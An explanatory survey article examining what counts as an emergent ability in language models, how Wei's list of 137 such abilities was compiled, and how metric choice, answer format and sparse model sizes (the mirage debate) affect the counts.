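# Surveys and counts of emergent abilities in language models

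## What counts as an emergent ability

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. For years, developers improved these models largely by scaling them up, using more text, more computation, and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Larger models usually do better at all kinds of tasks. But around 2022, researchers began collecting tasks that small models fail and larger ones suddenly manage, and they called these abilities emergent. The best-known list, by Jason Wei, has 137 entries. Physicists, philosophers and other machine-learning researchers use the word "emergent" for quite different things, so we need to settle what it means before we can judge that number.

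### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

The usual example is adding two three-digit numbers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects scores on this task for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model family (a set of models of different sizes that share one recipe). Models with up to about 6 billion parameters got roughly 1% or less of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. A plot of such scores against model size or training computation is called a scaling curve. This one stays flat for several orders of magnitude and then rises sharply.

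GPT-3 had no extra training for the test. The testers put a few solved sums in the prompt, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. This is called few-shot prompting, and picking up a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

On the flat part of the curve, the score is near-random, or close to what guessing would get. For sums, that is practically zero, since even the best fixed guess is right only about once in a thousand tries. Guessing scores higher on multiple-choice tests, such as 25% on MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar bend on MMLU. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Many of the other examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that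 appeared in 2022.

Despite these jumps on individual tasks, a model's average error at predicting text falls so regularly with scale that developers can calculate it in advance. Ganguli and colleagues compare this average to climate and performance on a single task to weather. Seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. Performance on one task is similarly hard to predict because the task is a tiny part of everything a model does.

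Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the metric. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) points out, a sum that is one digit off scores the same as one that is off by a billion digits. Suppose the correct answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right, independently, with probability *p*. Its exact-match score is then *p*⁴. As *p* rises from 0.32 to 0.53 to 0.95, the score rises from 1% to 8% to 81%. These values of *p* were chosen to fit GPT-3's curve and are not evidence about GPT-3 itself, but they show how a fairly steady gain in per-digit accuracy can look like a sudden jump in the exact-match score.

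Continuous metrics show gradual improvement that exact match misses. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, and the Brier score is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. If a model raises the probability of the correct sum from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss will fall, but it will still print a wrong answer and exact match will stay at zero.

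### Emergence as a change that comes with scale

The oldest definition goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adapted it for machine learning, defining emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale. The definition gives no test for whether a change is qualitative. Going from 1% to 80% accuracy on sums surely qualifies, but a translator that improves gradually from useless to usable over ten model sizes might qualify as well.

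*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) narrows Steinhardt's formula to a definition that can be checked against a graph. An ability is emergent in this sense if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random. A model can count as having an ability even if it fails most of the time. The paper's table lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, though the model at that size still got 92% of the additions wrong.

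Wei and colleagues add that such abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. That inference is weaker than it looks, because even when small models' scores are flat, some other measurement might give warning of a jump. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, cross-entropy loss was already improving at model sizes where the headline scores had not moved. They noted, fairly, that this neither explained the jumps nor predicted the scale at which they would occur.

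CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that Wei's one-line definition doesn't mention suddenness, although the paper plainly excludes abilities that arrive gradually. Read literally, the definition would include gradual gains, like the abilities that professional basketball players lacked at age five and developed through years of small improvements.

Whether an ability is "absent in smaller models" depends on which models researchers tested and how they tested them. GPT-3 never beat guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had suggested, so the task became an emergent ability because a larger model was trained. An ability can also lose that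 status when a smaller model shows it. In *Position*, an audit of five common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) object that Wei's definition is in doubt wherever researchers get the same behavior from a small model, as some have. They concede that those small models got a lot of extra help.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo restated the idea as two properties: sharpness, a seemingly instant switch from absent to present, and unpredictability, a switch at a scale nobody foresaw. They did so to argue that both result from the choice of metric and too little test data, a claim known as the mirage hypothesis. The distinction is useful whether or not they are right, because a jump can be steep and still be foreseeable to someone who tracks the right quantity.

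A further problem with sharpness, and the bigger one according to Rogers and Luccioni, is that model families come in few sizes, so a curve with points at 13, 70 and 150-odd billion parameters will look steep if scores change at all between them. Wei accepted this in 2023 but argued that tasks still differ in predictability, since developers can forecast some scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute but cannot forecast others from models trained with half of it. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the comparison is uneven. The thousandfold forecast comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the target beforehand and built for predictable scaling, while the twofold failures come from BIG-Bench tasks that no one had planned around. That seems right, and it means that whether an ability counts as unpredictable depends partly on how hard anyone tried to predict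 it.

### Emergence as something nobody put in

A second family of definitions calls a whole emergent if its behavior is hard to work out from its parts, whatever its scaling curve looks like. Ant colonies and market prices are stock examples. CSET distinguishes this older sense, which comes from the study of complex systems, from sudden scaling. Programmers specify only a neural network's structure and training procedure, so on this view everything the network learns is emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces the idea to John Hopfield, who proposed in 1982 that stable memories and categories could arise spontaneously as collective properties of a network of simple units. This definition doesn't help in counting emergent abilities, because the list would contain every skill of every model. Rogers and Luccioni make the same point about a closely related definition from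 philosophy. If it fits large language models, they argue, it also fits a tiny network that sorts film reviews into good and bad.

More commonly, researchers call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Rogers and Luccioni found both this usage and its opposite, in which emergent properties are those a model learned from its pre-training data. In lecture slides from 2025, Rogers asked whether people could just say "machine learning" for the opposite usage.

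"Not explicitly trained for" can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, the training data contained nothing that could teach the ability. On the loose reading, the data may have contained plenty that could, and the developers did not know. Rogers and Luccioni dismiss the loose reading because, on it, training a language model would only reveal what is on the web. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, but the web holds many chess transcripts. They say there is no evidence for the strict reading, because companies keep their training data secret and, even for open models, no one has a method for tracing an output to everything that might have supported it. The lack of such a method leaves the strict claim unproven but does not show that it is false.

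Rogers has also asked researchers about emergence. Rogers (2023), in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, opened a talk in Copenhagen by inviting the audience to answer live. *Facts on LLMs* (Rogers, 2025) reported an informal poll of 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing on what they meant by emergence and whether they believed in it. Most took it to mean roughly generalization, and most did not believe that language models have it. Someone who defines emergence as generalization and does not believe that models have it has not rejected Wei's claim about scaling curves, and may never have considered it.

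### Emergence as a simpler inner description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think most of this work misuses the word "emergence". In their example from physics, engineers can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Fluid dynamics is emergent because this shorter description works, and no abrupt change is required. They complain that the literature on language models has almost entirely lost this idea, and they single out the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. In their view, an ability is emergent only if the model performs well and researchers can find, inside the network, a small set of higher-level variables that explain the behavior without reference to individual weights.

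They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. Scaling: adding more of the same generic components produces a new internal organization that permits a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organization again permits a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations internally and uses them to work more accurately or more cheaply.
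4. Novel bases: it discovers new building blocks, an internal "alphabet", for encoding regularities.
5. Generalization: capabilities from one task serve to solve different ones.

A sudden jump can matter under the second condition, but only if a reorganization underlies it. Krakauer and colleagues apply this to double descent, in which the error of some networks on new data falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow. People have offered this pattern as a sign of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues reject it because ordinary polynomial regression does the same. They do accept work by Guth and Ménard, who found that in certain networks the peak of the curve coincides with a qualitative change in how the network encodes its inputs. They are imprecise about how many conditions are enough, writing "at least some" in one place and "one or more" in another.

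Their other distinction is about where the structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, complex behavior arises from many simple parts following simple rules. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, behave in complex ways because they have absorbed a great deal of structure from a complex environment. Emergence is possible in both, but outward behavior is weak evidence of it in knowledge-in systems, because training may have installed the ability piece by piece. No one calls it emergence when a computer program goes from useless to working in one step because its last loop was added.

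They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which is the ability to solve many problems with a few reusable ideas, and they credit language models with emergent capability at most. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most people would fail this standard for intelligence. In one classic experiment, only 3 of 15 participants solved a medical puzzle after reading a military story with the same solution, when no one told them the story was relevant. This objection challenges the account of emergent intelligence but doesn't affect the test for emergent capability.

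### Three cases

Three cases to compare are GPT-3's arithmetic, a translation skill that improves smoothly with size, and OthelloGPT. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small network, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, then found an internal representation of the board in it.

| Definition | Three-digit addition | Smoothly improving translation | Board model in OthelloGPT |
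|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative change brings qualitative change (Anderson, Steinhardt) | Yes | Arguable | No change of scale to judge |
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Sharp and unpredictable (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) | Yes by exact match, otherwise disputed | No | No |
| Not explicitly trained for, loose reading | Yes | Yes, in a general language model | Yes |
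| Nothing in the data to learn it from, strict reading | Unproven | Unproven | Arguable |
| Simpler internal description (Krakauer and colleagues) | Unproven | Unproven | Possible, evidence incomplete |

Translation improved smoothly in early scaling research, as Ganguli and colleagues recount. But a system built to translate is explicitly trained for the task, so translation can count as emergent under the loose reading only in a general language model. The strict reading is harder to apply. Rogers asks whether word lists, parallel texts, or all French would have to be missing from the training text before anyone called translation emergent.

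OthelloGPT was trained on moves, without pictures of the board. This makes it a better candidate for the strict reading than anything GPT-3 did, although the moves do determine the board. It also comes closest of the three cases to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' criteria, and it involved no scaling. They still hesitate to call it emergent, partly because another group argued that the supposed board model is a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less of a compression. They also see only weak evidence that the network relies on this model to choose legal moves.

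Of these three abilities, one counts as emergent under Wei's definition, all three under the loose reading of "not trained for", and none so far under Krakauer's definition.

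## Counts made by reading published scaling curves

Counting emergent abilities from scaling curves requires someone to read many curves and decide which ones stay flat and then rise. Wei and colleagues did this by hand for 210 BIG-Bench tasks, using results from GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA (another Google family). Two of them went through the tasks together and labeled a task emergent only when both confidently agreed. They set no numerical cutoff for "near-random" because they thought any cutoff would be as subjective as their own judgment.

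They published the name of every task under its label. Counting the names gives these totals:

| Label | Tasks | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% | Date understanding, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | Word unscrambling, spotting irony |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% | English proverbs, guessing a film from emoji |
| Flat (no model beats guessing) | 45 | 21% | Sudoku, checkmate in one move |
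| Other | 40 | 19% | Spelling bee, movie recommendation |

That makes 67 emergent tasks, or 32%. The "other" group includes 27 tasks on which models beat guessing by an amount unrelated to their size, and five on which models get worse as they grow. Most of the rest had too few questions or incomplete results. BIG-Bench's own arithmetic task is also in this group, because it emerged at 1 billion parameters and none of the labels covered that. A variant called modified arithmetic is among the 67, while five versions of "simple arithmetic" are among the smooth tasks.

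BIG-Bench's contributors had tagged their tasks with keywords, so Wei and colleagues could check whether some types of task were more likely to be emergent. The tags with the highest proportions of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had low proportions, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Most tags covered fewer than twenty tasks, and the team concluded that there was no clear trend. The flat tasks were easier to explain, since 8 of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat and these models only handle text.

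### How firm the labels are

Labels that two people agree on while working together are weaker evidence than labels they make separately and then compare, because there is no disagreement rate to check. Some of the labels are also hard to reconstruct. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that the largest PaLM model scored 55.3% on navigate, which asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, and 54.2% on hyperbaton, which asks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the natural order. Both tasks offer two answers, but Wei and colleagues labeled navigate flat and hyperbaton emergent. It is hard to see from these scores why the labels differ, though the two papers may have used different prompts, so this doesn't prove a mistake. Another task labeled emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each one is worth about three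 percentage points.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tests small models on some difficult BIG-Bench tasks using a stricter rule, fixed in advance. A task counts as absent from a model only if the model never scores more than 5 points above guessing under any of several conditions, including prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and one that explains the algorithm.

The number of models also matters. Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the model at which each of the 67 tasks emerged. For 25 tasks it was PaLM at 540 billion parameters, for 15 it was GPT-3 at 175 billion, and for 8 it was LaMDA at 137 billion. Each of those is the largest model in its family, so for 48 of the 67 tasks, the rise within the family is a single point at the end of the curve. PaLM has only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion). Three more tasks emerged at PaLM's smallest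 size, so they have no flat stretch within the PaLM family, and the "smaller models" that lack the ability come from other families.

Fourteen tasks emerged in PaLM at 62 billion parameters, although two larger models, GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion, were still near random on them. PaLM 62B also used slightly less training computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues note this and suggest that the cause could be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or the way PaLM splits numbers into single digits. Testing each difference separately would have been too expensive. The fourteen tasks therefore fit the description "absent in smaller models and present in larger ones" within the PaLM family, but not when all the models are plotted together.

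### From 67 tasks to 137 abilities

The blog post adds 70 entries to the 67 from BIG-Bench, for a total of 137. Of the 70, Wei gives the number of MMLU subjects as 51. Counting the rest gives 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques.

The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* presented Wei's list as a count of all the emergent abilities discovered so far, and the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also relies on the figure. Wei described it only as a compiled list and asked readers to email him anything missing. He opens the post by asking whether emergence is rare or common, but the list can't be used to answer that because nobody knows how many abilities went unlisted. A rate can be calculated only for the BIG-Bench and MMLU portions, where the total number of tasks is known.

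There is some double counting. Modified arithmetic, which emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, consists of three-digit addition and subtraction plus two-digit multiplication. Three-digit addition and subtraction also appear as a separate entry from the GPT-3 paper, at the same size. At least four of the techniques are closely related: chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to write out its reasoning before it answers), the same method without solved examples, the same method in other languages, and a majority vote over several chains of thought.

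TruthfulQA tests whether models answer truthfully when a popular falsehood is available. It made the list because Gopher's largest model scored more than 20% above random while the smaller ones did not beat guessing. GPT-3 did not beat guessing at any size, but the test's creators had picked questions to trip it up. The list counts TruthfulQA as an ability that depends on scale, but another classification by the same lead author, Wei, puts BIG-Bench's TruthfulQA task among the 27 on which models beat guessing regardless of scale.

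The 12 techniques had to meet a different standard. A technique counts as emergent if it gives no benefit, or does harm, until the model reaches a certain size. The "scratchpad" method, which trains a model to write down intermediate steps, starts to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, fewer than the 125 million in the smallest version of GPT-3. If the threshold is that low, "present in larger models" covers nearly every language model that people discuss.

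Thresholds for techniques have also changed quickly. In the original experiments, training on written instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at 68 billion, so the list gives 68 billion as its threshold. Shortly afterwards, another group got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an ability's threshold is not fixed.

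### The MMLU subjects

The count includes 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects (89%), compared with 32% of the tasks in BIG-Bench. The difference is probably because the 51 MMLU entries are not independent of each other, since it would be odd for school and university subjects to be nearly three times as prone to sudden jumps as a collection of tasks that ranges from proverbs to sudoku.

They all come from one model family, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and 44 of them are based on a single increase in model size, from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion. Training computation rises about 66-fold between those two sizes, with no model in between. Rogers and Luccioni object that widely spaced model sizes make any improvement look sudden, and this gap is an extreme case.

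Wei's list has the other seven subjects emerging at 7 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored around 25%, the guessing rate, in each of MMLU's four broad subject groups. With an average of about 246 test questions per subject, a guesser's score has a standard error of almost 3 points. Over 57 subjects, a guesser should score at least 5 points above 25% in about two of them by luck, so luck may explain some of the seven.

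The numbers also differ between the post and the paper. Wei and colleagues list 30 subjects for Chinchilla 70B and 26 for Gopher 280B, while the post lists 44 for Chinchilla 70B. The 30 may leave out subjects that Gopher had already managed, but neither the paper nor the post explains the difference.

A bigger problem is the answer format. MMLU normally shows the model a question with four options marked A to D, and the model has to produce the right letter. A model might have picked up that the Earth's core is mostly iron and still be unable to match "iron" to "B". The alternative is the cloze format, in which the tester leaves out the letters, puts each answer after the question in turn, and checks which one the model finds most probable (usually with a correction for length). Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, ran 15 open models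 both ways. Some of their MMLU scores:

| Model | Lettered format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | 60.7% |

In the lettered format, the two Pythia models are indistinguishable from random guessing, and the larger one scores slightly lower than the smaller. In the cloze format, both beat guessing and the larger one is clearly better. Falcon-7B and Llama2-7B are 18 points apart in the lettered format but only about 2 points apart in the cloze format. Most of the 18-point gap must come from how the models handle the letters, since they seem to have about the same knowledge.

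Gu and colleagues also observed a 7-billion-parameter model learning the format by testing it repeatedly during training. Its cloze scores were informative early on, but its lettered scores stayed random until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The lettered scores then rose sharply and overtook the cloze scores.

The amount of training text may explain part of the gap between Chinchilla's small and large models, since the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 199 billion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.34 trillion. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gopher's two largest models were trained on almost the same amount, 300 and 325 billion tokens, and only the larger one did well on MMLU. Gu and colleagues did not test Chinchilla or Gopher, so it is unknown how much the small versions would have gained without letters.

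Reading lettered options is arguably an ability too, and one that small models lacked. The cloze format also handles answers like "none of the above" badly and, as the bottom row of the table suggests, understates the ability of strong models. But if the format is what changed, it should be listed once, not separately under anatomy, marketing and world religions. Wei and colleagues treat MMLU as a single ability in their main set of graphs, and doing the same in the blog post would reduce the count from 137 to 87.

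This is now less of an obstacle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) scored MMLU only by answer letter, because all the models it compared did much better in that format.

### What became of the flat tasks

Wei and colleagues offered the 45 flat tasks as candidates for future emergence. Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues included at least five of them (formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, tracking shuffled objects and web of lies) in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. From the rest, they kept the tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater.

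The web of lies task asks whether a person is telling the truth, given a chain of statements about who lies. PaLM scored about 50% at every size with ordinary few-shot prompts, but with chain-of-thought prompts its score rose from around 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest. The models were the same and had no further training, so the "flat" label depended partly on the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had already suggested that the method helps most on multi-step problems where a large model's scaling curve is relatively flat.

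Further training could also raise scores on these tasks. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* reports that after a little more training with a different objective, the largest PaLM model's score on navigate rose from 55.3% to 67.0% without chain of thought.

BIG-Bench Hard is now nearly saturated. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models scored above 90% and that developers had stopped including the test in their reports. They built a harder replacement for each of the 23 tasks. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) describes the original as saturated for most modern models. In *Think Twice* (2026), small open base models running on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory scored as high as 81%. Very small models still struggle. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores about 20 on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, according to *Don't Train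 It, Write It*.

High scores on this test slightly overstate a model's ability. Kazemi and colleagues point out that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and that some tasks have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, which asks the model to name a shape from its drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are exactly three line commands. But guessing and shortcuts can't explain overall scores above 90%.

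### How common smooth improvement is

The hand labels put 58 of 210 BIG-Bench tasks in the smooth group, fewer than the 67 in the emergent groups. Without the 40 "other" tasks, the smooth share is still only 34%. These counts don't support the statement in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that performance on most of these tasks improved smoothly and predictably as models grew.

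The impression of smoothness may come from averages. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-Bench tasks, a subset they chose for comparison with Gopher and Chinchilla. The average rose roughly log-linearly, increasing by a similar amount each time the model's size was multiplied by the same factor. As in Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with climate and weather, an average can rise steadily even if scores on many single tasks jump, provided the jumps come at different sizes.

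Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted in a different way. They went back to the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks, which had included BIG-Bench tasks and other well-known tests, and asked whether each score could be forecast from the model's loss on ordinary text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely fit a curve like

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

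where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. A task that follows this curve becomes a straight line once the loss has gone through the exponential, so results from small models can be extended to larger ones.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) passed. The other 28 fell into five groups: inverse (scores get worse as models improve), nonmonotonic (scores change direction), noisy, trendless, and breakthrough (scores follow an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part). Only the breakthrough group resembles emergence as Wei and colleagues define it, so the 61% failure rate measures how often forecasts go wrong and is not an emergence rate. In both counts, a minority of tasks improved smoothly and predictably.

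Lourie and colleagues also checked whether a task keeps its label in a different study. They compared the earlier study with another that shared ten of its tasks and some of its training data. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one study and followed a clean, predictable curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had a visible trend in one study but not in the other, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to show one. The studies used different model architectures and prompts and, for CommonsenseQA, different numbers of answer choices.

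## Recounting with other metrics and prompts

A task's label can change when a second team trains and tests new models. It can also change without new models, because different metrics can give the same answers very different scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring.

### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

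Their argument begins with the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a cross-entropy loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. That makes the probability that the model gives the correct token

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and p climbs gently toward 1 as N grows. If errors are independent, the p⁴ score for four-digit sums becomes about p^L for an answer of L tokens, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer:

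| p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one expected error, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds 14 points to the exact-match score and the second adds 42. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo know that real errors are not independent and use the power law only as an illustration.

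Small tests flatten the bottom of the curve further. A model with p = 0.3 gets 0.24% of five-token answers right. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about 78% of the time, and the ability would appear absent.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single token. The score on a question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one, even if the probabilities change only slightly. This part of the argument is weaker, because it explains a jump in the average score only if many questions flip at about the same model size. Unless the questions are about equally hard, they will flip at different sizes and the average will rise gradually.

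### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested GPT-3, in the four sizes OpenAI then offered to the public, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact match showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the improvement looked gradual. When they generated more test questions, every model beat guessing even on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

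They next ran a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench and found that at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence on any task. When they re-analyzed Wei's hand labels, two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent cases. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 39 metrics include some, such as "gender minority stereotype score", that probably served very few tasks and so had little chance to show a jump. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are across BIG-Bench, since they would dominate the emergent tasks anyway if they dominated the whole benchmark.

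A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps in multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score. But Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the check covered three tasks, one of which was not emergent under the original metric either.

The last test deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. Counting only the reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff produced a sudden "ability". Networks that classify handwritten digits also seemed to jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole batch correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of metric can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly, but they don't show how often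 this happened in language models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, but they allow that others may be genuine. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, which the published version softened to "possibly responsible for some".

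### The emergence score

To search BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, they borrowed a formula from its developers, who had called it "breakthroughness", according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). List a family's scores y₁, y₂, … from the smallest model to the largest. Then

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the difference between neighboring scores. The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. Here is how it works on some invented scores:

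| Scores, smallest model to largest (%) | Range | Root of median squared step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.1, 60 | 58 | 0.1 | 580 |
| 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.1, 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The top row is an example from Berti and colleagues, who object that the mirage paper counts a case as emergent only when its score exceeds 100. They think scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too, and that even the 8.5 in their example suggests a discontinuous jump. But the main text of the mirage paper states no cutoff of 100. It describes the score as only suggesting emergence, which is why the paper also uses the hand labels.

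Lowering the cutoff wouldn't help much. A cutoff of 20 would still exclude the model family that jumps from 20% to 90%, and it would admit the one that rises only from 2% to 5%. The formula mostly measures how flat the curve is outside the jump. If the small models all get exactly zero, as they often do on exact match, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no score. With only three model sizes, as in PaLM, the score can never exceed 2, and a flat start followed by a jump gets 1.4, less than a straight line gets. The number of model sizes and the noise among the weakest models can therefore affect the score more than the jump itself.

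Berti and colleagues also object to token edit distance. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that prints 2724 is one edit away, but it is off by 7,000. A close answer can also score badly, since 9999 is off by one from 10000 but shares no digit with it. So edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, and a model could improve its score just by learning that the answer should have four digits. The mirage argument can still hold, because it requires only a measure that reveals steady change in the outputs, but it is less clear that this change is progress in addition.

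Berti and colleagues also object to the graphs from the larger tests, which plot accuracy on a logarithmic scale. A rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest on such a scale, but they note that it is still a big jump. They are right, but if small models score above zero and follow a regular curve on the logarithmic plot, someone could have used that curve to predict the jump. They also point out that the curve was matched to the theory only by eye, with no error bounds or statistical test.

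### What the 2022 paper had already tried

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, three requiring written answers and three multiple-choice, they found that LaMDA's scores stayed near random up to about 27 billion parameters while its loss improved. This suggests that the small models were learning something about the tasks.

The early improvement in loss partly supports the mirage argument. But on the three written tasks (modified arithmetic, word unscrambling and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet), the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. On the multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave more probability to both the wrong and right answers, and accuracy rose when the two probabilities diverged.

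They also rescored three written tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with reference texts. Scores on all three tasks still jumped. Berti and colleagues treat this as evidence that some abilities are emergent whatever the metric, but a metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. Standard BLEU looks for matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, both BLEU and ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate rose slightly. One of the tasks that Berti and colleagues cite, periodic elements, is also on Wei's own list of smoothly improving tasks. Stronger evidence comes from later training runs in which jumps persisted under loss or the Brier score.

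### Wei's replies to the critics

In May 2023 Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered the main criticisms one by one.

| Criticism | Wei's reply |
|---|---|
| Jumps depend on harsh metrics, and softer ones improve smoothly. | Exact match is often what people want. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. |
| The logarithmic size axis creates the bend. | The arithmetic spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis. Developers also scale models by multiples, so a logarithmic axis is natural. |
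| There is no reason to expect a straight line on these axes. | Putting the error rate on a logarithmic scale as well leaves the shape unchanged. |
| With more model sizes, the jump would fill in. | Maybe, but the curve would still be flat and then rise, and the flat part would not help anyone predict the rise. |

The reply about the size axis seems right. The reply about straight lines does not address the mirage argument, which predicts a gentle curve for the logarithm of accuracy, not of the error rate. Wei avoided the logarithm of accuracy because accuracy is often zero, and zero has no logarithm. The larger arithmetic tests were built to solve this problem.

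Wei and the critics agree about the metric more than it seems. Both accept that exact-match scores jump and that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric. If you need a correct sum, a model that gets four digits out of five right is useless, so for you the ability does appear late. That doesn't settle whether something sudden happened inside the model.

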